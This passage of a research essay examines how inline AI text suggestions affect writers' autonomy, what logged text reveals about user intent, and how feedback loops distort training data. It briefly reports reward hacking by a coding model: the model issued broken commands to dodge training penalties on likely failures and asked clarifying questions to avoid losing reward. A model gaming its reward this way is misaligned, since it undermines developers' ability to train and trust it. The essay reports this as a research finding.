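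Draxler and colleagues found that personalisation did not change the ghostwriter effect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "personalisation" covers different things. Zhang and colleagues changed how the suggestions sounded, while Qin and colleagues changed the material the suggestions drew on and gave people extra work.

### What people can't report

Qin and colleagues measured autonomy by how much people agreed with three statements: that they were writing while the AI assisted, that the result matched their intention and plan, and that they had full control over the content. The parent in the example could agree with all three. The letter matches the parent's plan, because the plan changed when the assistant mentioned sleep. The parent also had control over the content, since they could have deleted the sentence.

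A parent who had meant to write about sleep from the start would give the same answers, so the questionnaire can't distinguish people the suggestion didn't influence from people it influenced without their noticing. A larger sample wouldn't help, because both parents are honestly reporting the same feeling.

Writers can also feel less ownership without losing any autonomy. Someone who knows exactly what they want to say, and accepts an AI's wording of it, might feel less ownership because the writing took so little work. Felt ownership may also depend on how included the writer feels. When Kadoma and colleagues asked people to write requests for a promotion with an AI's suggestions, those who felt more included reported more agency and ownership, and their sense of control fell less as they accepted more suggestions.

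People's sense of ownership or autonomy can be a poor guide to how much they contributed to a text. When Zhang and colleagues matched suggestions to people's style, both their sense of ownership and the share of text that came from the model rose. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people whose essays were 92% unchanged AI text still rated their autonomy slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

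Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, compared how much control people felt they had with how carefully they checked suggestions. They asked 48 people to write cover letters with an assistant designed to put a language error in two of every five suggestions. Beforehand, some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the explanation accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and had more language errors in their final text (*d* = 0.67), but both groups reported similarly high control and ownership.

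In interviews, participants said they felt in control because they could choose when to ask for suggestions and could reject them. Those are good reasons to think they had options, but they don't show how carefully participants chose. The evidence is modest. The analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had indicated the opposite. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in how much control people felt.

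To detect influence that people don't notice, researchers need to compare them with unaided writers, as in the opinion experiments. Questionnaires are still useful for studying people's sense of ownership. Someone who doesn't feel that a letter is theirs may check it less carefully or be less willing to defend it.

### When typing is the obstacle

Without suggestions, some people write only what their time, strength or vocabulary allows, so their unaided text may not fully express what they mean. This is easy to overlook when comparing it with assisted writing.

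Suggestions can give users more choice, especially people who can't speak and use a communication aid, such as an app that displays or reads out what they type. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) report in *I, Robot?* that users of such aids typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while people speak at 125 to 185. By the time a user has typed a joke, the conversation may have moved on. Dropping the joke for lack of time isn't really a free choice. A suggestion that lets the person tell it in time gives them an option they wouldn't have in practice with an empty text box.

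Tobias Weinberg, the lead researcher, has used communication aids for more than a decade and studied how suggestions affected him. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. For seven months he logged his side of face-to-face conversations, almost 20,000 messages. The team then trained a model on these messages, and he used its inline suggestions daily from June to August 2025.

One of his diary entries describes a real case much like the parent's. While he was explaining a study, the model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't intended to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate and helpful. He felt that such suggestions let him express richer ideas with less effort, and that the message still reflected what he meant. The model supplied part of the content, but he knew the subject well enough to check it and was glad he had included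 it.

The suggestions also helped him speak in his own way. When he explained his research to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mix of Spanish and English, he typed only 8 of the message's 25 words himself. Once, on the subway, he waited to explain his research until his phone reconnected because he knew the model would phrase it well, so he had decided what to talk about before he saw any suggestion.

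Most of the time he didn't need the model, and he accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but the gain is uncertain because his speed varied greatly and the comparison wasn't randomised. During more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. In conversations that jumped between research and everyday topics, he found that most completions led towards things he hadn't meant to bring up. A friend told him they always wondered whether he or the AI was talking.

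One person's experience can't show how common such benefits and problems are. Weinberg also had less to gain than many others, because even without suggestions he typed about twice as fast as users of communication aids usually do. Someone who selects letters with their eyes would save more effort with each good suggestion, but Weinberg and colleagues note that rejecting or editing a bad one can take such users disproportionate effort. The argument that suggestions are harmless because people can easily refuse them is therefore weakest for some of the people who most need suggestions.

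Earlier research shows that users of communication aids know about the trade-off between speed and authorship. When they were short of time, some willingly gave up some authorship, while others worried about authenticity. Valencia and colleagues found that users didn't want to seem lazy or inauthentic. In a consultation by Griffiths and colleagues, users and practitioners feared that AI would make people's voices more alike and credit them with words that weren't theirs.

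The trade-off may be less severe when the user decides on the message first. Cai and colleagues worked on a system that uses a language model to expand abbreviations into full text for people who type with their eyes. The user already has a sentence in mind, so the model can do most of the typing without supplying the reasons.

Many second-language writers can recognise a good sentence that they couldn't have written, so a suggestion can help them say what they mean. In Buschek and colleagues' email experiment, non-native speakers accepted more suggestions than native speakers, perhaps because they needed more help or because they were less confident in judging the English.

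Direct evidence on non-native speakers' autonomy is scarce. Rismani and colleagues found no significant difference between native and non-native speakers in how many faulty suggestions they accepted, but all the participants used English daily at work or in their studies. The results might differ for people who are still learning English.

Accepting a suggested phrase saves a slow typist more time than a fast one. The effort of typing also influences what people write, yet few would call an unaided text less autonomous because its writer was tired of typing. But effort doesn't always make people say less. In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, people wrote long captions without suggestions.

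Help with wording can also make people feel that their own way of writing is wrong. *Should AI Mimic People?* describes interviews with and observations of 13 Black American users of AI writing tools. They valued help with their style, but the tools failed to recognise common names and expressions in African American Vernacular English. Participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating, and felt that the technology "wasn't built for us".

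One way to avoid this is to train a model on a person's own messages, as Weinberg's team did. His model used Argentine slang and could switch languages mid-sentence. But he talked differently because he knew the app was storing his words. He swore less, avoided some dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out more messages, partly because he didn't trust the model to swear or joke at the right moment. As a result, the model's suggestions were based on more careful language than he normally used.

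## What does the text still show about what the user meant?

Even the messages Weinberg typed himself were an imperfect record of how he speaks, and suggestions make such a record harder to interpret. The words people type unaided depend on their vocabulary, patience and typing speed as well as on what they mean. When people accept suggestions, the wording also depends on what the system proposed, and a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell which words were typed and which were accepted.

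### What an acceptance shows

People accept a suggestion when it is close enough to what they want to be worth the typing it saves. As a rule:

accept if loss from inexact wording < effort of typing your own words − effort of accepting

A participant in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) described almost exactly this rule. In the study, 14 students and recent graduates thought aloud while writing film reviews with and without inline suggestions from GPT-2. This participant took suggestions that resembled what they were about to write, on the condition that "the basic meaning of the sentence should remain the same". For example, they accepted a remark that the acting was top-notch because it was good enough. Another participant's review of a different film has the same phrase.

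An acceptance therefore puts an upper limit on how much the difference in wording mattered to the person, and that limit is higher for people who write slowly. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024) estimates that people using a device that reads handwriting from muscle signals need 521 milliseconds to write a character and 40 to read one. "Run the tests" has 13 characters, so writing it would take them about 6.8 seconds, compared with about 2.6 for someone who types 60 words a minute. The slower writer has more reason to accept an instruction that isn't quite right, so their acceptance shows less about what they wanted.

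Accepting a suggestion sometimes saves no effort. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites research in which selecting a word on a phone took up to three times as much effort as an ordinary keystroke. Someone who accepts a word with one letter left to type probably has another reason, such as being unsure how to spell it.

The rule fits the text that people leave in place better than it fits the moment they press Tab. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to use GitHub Copilot and then label recordings of their own sessions with what they were doing at each point. The programmers accepted 12% of suggestions when they were thinking about what new code to write, but 98% when they had decided to check the suggestion later, in some cases just to see the code in colour instead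 of grey. They went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had accepted to check later, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

An acceptance therefore depends partly on a state of mind that the log doesn't record. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), which uses the same sessions, includes this hidden state in its formula for the probability of acceptance, alongside the code and the suggestion. Acceptance also depends on stable differences between people. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits helped distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones in a large industrial dataset.

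### How much information is lost?

In the earlier coding example, suppose 60% of users want the assistant to run the tests (A) and 40% want to know why the bug happened (B). Without suggestions, they all type what they want, so the text shows which group each person belongs to. Now the assistant suggests "Run the tests". All the A users accept, and so do 30% of the B users, who would have preferred an explanation but not enough to type the question instead.

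The log now contains A messages from the 60% of users who meant A and from another 12% (0.3 × 40%) who meant B. So 72% of the messages are A and 28% are B. The probability that someone who sent A meant it is 60 / 72, or about 0.83.

Information theory gives a way to measure the damage. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. Before reading a message, an observer's average uncertainty about what its sender wants is

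0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

Unaided text removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 0.97 bits about the user's intention. With the suggestion, a B message still leaves no doubt, but an A message leaves

0.83 × log₂(1/0.83) + 0.17 × log₂(1/0.17) = 0.65 bits

Since 72% of messages are A, the average uncertainty left after reading a message is 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.47 bits. The text now carries 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50 bits of information about intention, roughly half as much as before.

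Only 12% of users sent something other than what they would have typed, but the loss is much larger because nobody can tell which A messages came from those users, so every A message is in doubt. Marking accepted messages wouldn't help in this example, because all the A messages were accepted. Monitoring only the variety of messages would miss most of the problem, since the 72/28 split still has 0.86 bits of variety, compared with 0.97 for the original 60/40 split.

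The 30% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for next-prompt suggestions. Whatever it is, the user can only accept a suggestion or not, so that choice gives at most one bit of information on average about what they want, however long the suggestion is. If the user types thirty words themselves, those words can give far more information.

### Whose meaning goes missing

No A user lost anything in this example. A system usually suggests what its model considers likely, so people with common intentions tend to see the words they would have written themselves, while others see words that don't match what they meant. The rarer an intention is, the harder its loss is to notice. If only 5% of users wanted an explanation and 30% of them accepted the suggestion, more than 98% of the A messages would be genuine, but the log would still show an A message for three in ten of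 the people who wanted an explanation.

The same applies to single words. A word the model gives a one-in-two chance carries one bit of information, and a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance carries about ten. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use this idea to estimate how much of an AI-assisted text comes from a person. They calculate how much less surprising the text becomes when the model has the person's input, then divide by the text's total surprise. Texts that a model had polished from a full human draft scored highest, and texts it had written from just a title or subject scored lowest. The words a model can't predict can therefore reveal the most about the individual, and people left those words out of their photo captions when the keyboard offered suggestions.

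Surprising words don't always show what the user meant, though. Some are just typing errors. Others only reveal who wrote the text, as Malik and Awan (2026) show in *The Assistant Erased You*. They had a small language model rewrite blog posts, emails and news articles to sound clearer and more professional, then tested whether software could still identify the writers. For 50 bloggers, a style-sensitive program's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%, although the rewritten posts stayed close in meaning to the originals. Its accuracy hardly changed for news articles, because each journalist covered a particular subject.

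Rewriting a whole message changes far more than accepting a few words does, so these figures don't carry over to ghost text. But they show that a text can lose most traces of its author and keep most of its message. That loss matters much more to a reader who wants to know who wrote something or how they talk than to one who only wants to know whether the user asked for tests.

People with very unusual intentions may also lose less of what they meant than people with slightly unusual ones. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) built a mathematical model of users who weigh a poor match against the effort of explaining what they want. In the model, users with common preferences accept the AI's default output. Those with less common preferences tell the AI what they want, and those with the rarest do the work without AI, so their output matches their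 preferences exactly. The mismatch is greatest for users whose preferences are only just common enough for them to accept the default.

In the coding example, someone who is curious about the bug might settle for running the tests, but someone who wants to rewrite the program in another language will say so. The model can't show how many people are in each group. It also assumes that people who decline the AI's help produce exactly what they would have produced without the offer, but the evidence on self-typed text gives some reason to doubt this.

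### From typed text to one key press

The table ranks text by how well it usually shows what the user meant, from best to worst.

| How the text got there | What it shows | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Typed before any suggestion appeared | What the person chose to say | They may have lacked the time or the words |
| Typed after seeing a suggestion | What they preferred to the suggestion, if they read it | The suggestion may have supplied the topic or provoked a reaction |
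| Accepted, then edited | What they cared enough to change | They may only have tolerated the rest |
| Accepted whole | That the wording was close enough | They may not have checked it |
| Sent with one key | That sending it seemed better than typing | They may not have read it, and had no draft to correct |

The order has exceptions. One of the film reviewers thought a film was "okay-ish", became annoyed by a series of positive suggestions, and responded to "this movie is very good" by typing that it was not good. The reviewer's own words were harsher than their original opinion.

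Exposure can also change someone's words without changing their meaning. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes experiments in which people asked a simulated database which "college" someone attended, and it used the word "school" in its answer. Even though the answer showed that their own word had worked, people switched to the database's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% of the time when speaking. The switch would mislead anyone studying their vocabulary, but not someone who wanted to know what they were asking.

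A small edit can be strong evidence of what the user meant. Another reviewer, who hated a film, accepted most of the suggested phrase "made it all the more interesting" but changed the last word to "tiresome". The system wrote most of the characters in the final phrase, but the reviewer's one word reversed its meaning. Buschek and colleagues found that people edited 21.3% of the phrases they accepted in emails. The lack of an edit is weaker evidence, because the writer may have been satisfied or may not have been paying attention.

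The last two rows differ because a draft lets the user change a suggestion after accepting it. The programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study often did so. When a single press of Enter accepts and sends a suggestion, as in Qwen Code, the user has to notice any problem while the words are still grey.

### What a rejection shows

When someone reads a suggestion and then types something else, the acceptance rule implies that the loss from using the suggestion would have been greater than the effort saved. A considered rejection therefore sets a minimum for how much the difference between the suggestion and their own words mattered to them, whereas an acceptance sets a maximum. The minimum is higher if typing is hard for the person.

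However, most rejections are not considered decisions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people pressed Escape for only 0.6% of the suggestions they rejected. They dismissed the rest by continuing to type, usually too soon to have read them. People may also read a suggestion and reject it even though it was right. One film reviewer saw a suggestion that made a point they already had in mind but typed it themselves, explaining, "I don't want any influence. I want to type it out." Eye-tracking research that Li and Feit cite also found that people often type a word by hand when it is already in the list of suggestions.

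Clicks on search results pose a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes a system that treats a click on the third result as a sign that the person preferred it to the two above it, but not as a sign that the result was good. A message that someone types after seeing a suggestion likewise shows, at most, that they preferred it to the suggestion.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to many kinds of behaviour, including pushing a robot away or switching it off. They treat each action as an implicit choice that gives evidence of what the person wants. Interpreting a choice requires knowing what the options were, so an analyst would need a log of the suggestions people saw as well as the messages they sent.

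### When choices depend on presentation

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. This inference fails when the same people would choose differently under a different default. Economists have proposed several solutions.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a cautious criterion. Roughly, they count *x* as unambiguously chosen over *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Consider a B user who asks why the bug happened when the box is empty but sends "Run the tests" when the assistant suggests it. This user has not unambiguously chosen either message, so the criterion gives no answer for the people whose choices the suggestion changed. Bernheim explains elsewhere that the framework defines welfare directly by choice, without reference to well-being or underlying aims. A reader of the log therefore can't use it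 to establish that the user "really" wanted to ask the question.

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) infer more about people's preferences by making more assumptions. In a 2018 working-paper version, they imagine a company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it, and if they have to opt out, 65% allow it and 35% refuse.

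Customers who went against the default reveal the most about their preferences. If a default only ever moves people towards itself, the 40% who opted in would also have allowed it under the other default, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. Of these 75% of customers, about 53% (40 / 75) prefer to allow it. The remaining 25% accept whichever default they get, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of all customers who prefer to allow it could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

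The same reasoning works for the coding assistant if it suggests A to a random half of users and B to the other half. Suppose 30% of the users who want A accept B when it is suggested, and 30% of those who want B accept A. When the assistant suggests A, 28% of users go against it and send B. When it suggests B, 42% go against it and send A. The estimated share who want A is 42 / (42 + 28) = 60%, which is correct.

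But the two groups may not be equally easy to sway. If only 10% of A users accept B's message, 54% of users send A when the assistant suggests B. The estimate is then 54 / (54 + 28) = 66%, which is too high. Goldin and Reck warn about this problem because people are more likely to reject a default when more is at stake for them. In data on workplace pensions, they found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. The wider range is safer because it still includes the true 60%, running from 54% to 72% in this case.

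Text suggestions can break two of the assumptions. The first is that the default pulls everyone in the same direction, but the reviewer became harsher in response to praise. Goldin and Reck show that if many people react like that, the estimate moves towards 50%. The second is that the presentation changes what people choose but not what they prefer, and breaking this one is more serious. The parent who read a suggestion about teenagers' sleep now wants to write about sleep, so comparing letters written with and without the suggestion wouldn't reveal one stable intention behind both.

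### Unaided text is an imperfect record too

The coding example assumes that unaided text shows perfectly what people want, which is unfair to suggestions. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, a 1987 study of the words people choose spontaneously, found surprisingly large variation. According to Brennan, the chance that two people would pick the same term for the same computer command was only 7% to 18%. In an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time. Single-word commands are an extreme case, since a full sentence gives more context, but they show that a person's own words can be a poor guide to what they want.

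People who are tired, lack the right term or don't know what they could ask for may recognise a suggested phrase as better than the one they would have typed. One film reviewer was writing "warm and funny", noticed "heartwarming" in a suggestion, and changed the phrase to "funny and heartwarming" because they thought it was better. The only evidence that it was closer to their meaning is their own judgement, and people may be too generous to a phrase already on the screen. But the reviewer had their own phrase to compare it with, which makes the judgement more credible.

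A change to the coding example shows how a suggestion could improve the record of what users meant. Suppose a quarter of the B users can't put their question into words, so they type something that reads like a request for tests. What users type unaided then carries 0.56 bits of information about what they want. If the assistant offers both messages and everyone recognises the one they meant, the figure rises to 0.97. If it offers only "Run the tests", and 30% of the B users who could have asked their question accept it, the figure falls to 0.34.

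A suggestion is most likely to make the text a better record of what the user meant when they already know roughly what they want, struggle to express it, and can find it among the options. A choice between two plausible requests also gives more information about what they meant than a choice between accepting a single suggestion and typing. A single suggestion adds less for someone who has little trouble typing, and it can still lead them away from what they meant.

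Some people have nothing in mind when a suggestion appears. One reviewer was stuck after the first sentence and took a suggestion because "that option works". The reviewer had no earlier intention for the text to misrepresent, but a reader would be wrong to assume the reviewer held that view before seeing the suggestion. Reviewers who already had an idea often gave up their own wording for it, but the researchers didn't see any of them abandon the idea. That is encouraging, although the study was small and GPT-2's suggestions were probably much easier to resist than a current model's.

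Typed text also shows that someone cared enough to type it, and suggestions weaken that evidence even when they match the person's meaning exactly. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models a similar loss but adds that, where jobs are easier to find, language models might help workers say what kind of job they want. A letter could then be better evidence of what an applicant wants but worse evidence of their ability.

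## What happens when the text is used to train models or as evidence?

A search engine that learns its completions from past queries learns partly from queries that its own completions produced. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, calls this a "destructive feedback loop". Some people click an offensive completion because it startles them, and each click adds another copy of the query to the log. When the engine next retrains, the completion looks more popular, and nothing in the log corrects the mistake. Hiemstra argues from how these systems work and doesn't measure how strong the loop is.

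An engine can avoid the loop by taking completions from text that searchers didn't write. Hiemstra tried the clickable words of links, using 46 million of them from a 2009 crawl of the web, and compared them with completions from 3.3 million queries in a 2006 log from the search engine AOL. The test was to predict 952 other queries from the same log. A method scored 1 if the right query came first in its list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Links did better than the log once the user had typed two words (0.415 against 0.354 on average), but worse after only five characters (0.180 against 0.227). People can also plant misleading links, and links may be slow to reflect new events.

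### When does a loop settle?

In the coding example, 60% of users want tests (A) and 40% want an explanation of the bug (B), but 30% of the B users accept "Run the tests", so A makes up 72% of the log. Now suppose the developer retrains the assistant on each new log, and that the suggestion becomes more tempting as A looks more common. Specifically, B users accept it with a probability equal to half of A's share in the previous log:

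new share of A = 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.5 × old share of A)

In the first round, 30% of B users accept, which is half of A's 60% share. In the second round, 36% accept, which is half of 72%, and A's share of the log rises to 74.4%. It settles at 75%, where the formula returns the same share. If B users instead accept with a probability equal to A's full share, the log approaches 100% A.

| Log | Half of A's share | A's full share |
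|---|---|---|
| Before suggestions | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 72% | 84% |
| Round 2 | 74.4% | 93.6% |
| Round 3 | 74.9% | 97.4% |
| In the end | 75% | 100% |

In the first version, at least half of the B users refuse A however common it looks, so B never disappears from the log. In the second, fewer of them refuse as A becomes more common, and the log eventually contains no requests for an explanation, although 40% of users still want one.

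In both versions, suggestions never change what people want. Suppose instead that one in ten of the B users who accept the suggestion wants A from then on. After the first round, 61.2% of users want A, and the shift continues until no B users are left, even in the version that would otherwise have stopped at 75%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this kind of loop mathematically. In its model, users select some of a system's outputs, the developer retrains the system on the selection, and users' preferences drift towards what the new system produces.

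The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining in such a setting repeats one step:

next model = the model with the lowest average error on data that appear while the current model is in use

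A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. In the first version of the coding example, a model that predicts 75% A is stable because the log it produces is also 75% A. The model is wrong about what users want, but checking it against the log can't reveal the error.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. The loss is the formula that scores the model's errors. γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its lowest point, and β measures how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. If the assistant predicts A's share and the developer scores it by squared error, the right-hand side is 1. Since ε is 0.2 in the first version and 0.4 in the second, the theorem guarantees that both converge. The second converges on 100%, so convergence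 doesn't protect the B users.

Without a condition of this kind, retraining may never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A group of users who always contradicted the assistant could cause similar swings.

A stable model also does not always have the lowest error on the data it creates. In the first version of the coding example, if B users accept with half the probability the model gives A, predicting 83% gives a lower squared error than the stable 75%, and the lowest possible. Overstating A leads more B users to accept it, which makes the log more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who tuned the assistant for accuracy on live data could therefore push users towards A without meaning to.

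The way an assistant chooses among likely suggestions can also affect whether bias grows when its output becomes training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label calls them all nurses, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. If the model instead picks labels at random in proportion to the data, it calls two thirds of them nurses and preserves the ratio. In the paper's experiments with generated text, random sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and made toxicity and repetition grow from round to round.

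The coding assistant could do the same by suggesting A to a random 60% of users and B to the other 40%. If 30% of the people who see the wrong suggestion accept it, 7.2% of all users switch from A to B and 7.2% switch from B to A, so A's share of the log stays at 60%. But about one message in seven would still misstate what its sender wanted, and the suggestion would be right for only 52% of users instead of 60%. Few companies would make their suggestions worse to get a more accurate log.

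Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far bias can grow. If each new model's output is at most δ more biased than its training data, and every round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, the total increase in bias never exceeds

((m + k) / m) × δ

The limit is 2δ if people supply half of the new examples and 10δ if they supply a tenth. The proof requires that the model has not influenced the people's examples, but suggestions may have influenced text typed beside them. In the second version of the coding example, showing no suggestions to one user in ten would stop the log at about 94% instead of 100%, which would keep B from disappearing but leave it badly undercounted.

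### Model collapse

Researchers have studied a more extreme loop, in which models train on text written entirely by earlier models. This can damage the later models, an effect usually called *model collapse*. The best-known paper on it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024). News coverage suggested that even small amounts of AI text would eventually ruin future models.

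That is probably too pessimistic. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set, and the next model was trained from scratch. Errors on test text rose round after round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

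Their mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model helps explain the difference. If new data replace old data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added by round *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. For images of faces, however, accumulating data slowed the damage but did not stop it, and the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

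Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains why researchers could disagree about whether the same graph showed collapse. They argue that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers deleting all their old data after each round of training. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously, and this is the most relevant danger for text suggestions. If only 5% of users ask why a bug happened, a model could lose that request altogether while its average error hardly changed.

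Keeping old data helps less in the coding example than in these experiments. Suppose the developer trains on all the logs so far, each of equal size, and B users accept the suggestion with a probability equal to half of A's share in the combined data. That share is 66% after one round with suggestions and 68.4% after two, instead of 72% and 74.4%. It still rises towards 75%, because the original log makes up less of the combined data each round. The developer needs new text from people who saw no suggestions. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) similarly concludes that training on mixtures of real and synthetic data can go on safely as long as every round includes real data. It adds that text people produce together with AI fits neither category, and calls for theories that cover it.

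Accepted suggestions also differ from a model's raw output because a person has selected them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining on what users select has the same effect as training the model to satisfy their preferences, even if nobody intended that. This can improve the model, since people reject its mistakes. But if all selections follow a single standard, the variety in its output can disappear. According to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), mixing in real data restores only part of that variety, and alternating between two groups' conflicting preferences works better.

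### Training on acceptance

Some developers train models directly on whether users accept suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a filter for code suggestions that learns to treat accepted suggestions as good and ignored or dismissed ones as bad. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor used acceptance to train the model that writes the suggestions. This model, Cursor Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

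In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when users have more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The actual rule also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code. The method requires data on how users react to the current model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect data for the next.

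The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, which makes it easier to concentrate.

But the reward is the same whether a suggestion is exactly what the user meant or just good enough to save some typing. A system might have two possible suggestions for a reply to a colleague's draft. "The budget leaves out travel" is exactly what 30% of users want to say, and the rest reject it. "Looks good, with a few small changes" is nobody's first choice, but 60% would settle for it. Under the simplified rule, the expected reward is 0.05 for the specific reply and 0.35 for the vague one, so a system trained this way would learn to suggest the vague one.

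These numbers are invented, and other factors can counteract the tendency. Vague code doesn't run, so programmers have more reason to reject it than email writers have to reject a vague sentence. Smart Reply got more clicks when its three replies differed in meaning, so training on clicks would probably have preserved that variety. But ghost text usually shows one suggestion at a time, which favours whatever the most people will tolerate.

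The labels "accepted" and "rejected" are also noisy measures of what users think of a suggestion. Programmers sometimes accept code to check it later, and may then delete it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so anyone who stops to think for longer is recorded as rejecting it. The improvement RLinf reports comes from another AI's scores, not from users' reactions.

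### Learning from what users leave behind

When a programmer ignores a suggestion and types something else, their code shows the model's developer a better answer, but training that only rewards accepted suggestions uses nothing beyond the refusal. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from the code the programmer ends up with. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves on, then takes whatever code is now between those two pieces of text, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, edited it or wrote the code from scratch. A second model trims this code to a reasonable length for a suggestion, and the first model learns to produce it.

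Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 25.0% with the older model and 37.6% with the one trained by Echo. Acceptance is an odd measure for a method meant to look beyond acceptance, but the improvement is large and appeared in every programming language listed.

Dong and colleagues call the final code "irrefutable ground truth", although they later concede that it may be a developer's temporary "compromise". When a programmer accepts a suggestion without editing it, the suggestion goes back into training as if the programmer had written it, which continues the feedback loop. Echo gives less weight to edits to which a model assigns very low probability, such as large pasted blocks. This removes noise, but it can also discount the text that most clearly shows what a particular person wanted.

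GitHub's AI-graded training relies less on users' reactions. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), one of the AI judges compares each suggestion with a reference edit, and a suggestion less complete than the reference gets no reward, however good it is otherwise. The model can't raise this reward by making suggestions that people merely tolerate, but it may learn the AI judges' preferences.

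Cursor has extended its method from suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up, and that the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. They also found that the model had learned to exploit the reward. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system left attempts with broken commands out of training. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

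Next-prompt suggestions could distort this kind of signal. Suppose a user is unhappy with an answer but accepts the grey suggestion "Run the tests" instead of typing a complaint. A system that detects dissatisfaction from follow-up messages would count the answer as a success. Qwen Code's filter makes this more likely because it blocks evaluative remarks, so the suggestion is never a complaint. To avoid the mistake, a developer would have to mark accepted suggestions and keep the marks attached when the conversations become training data.

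### Testing on assisted text

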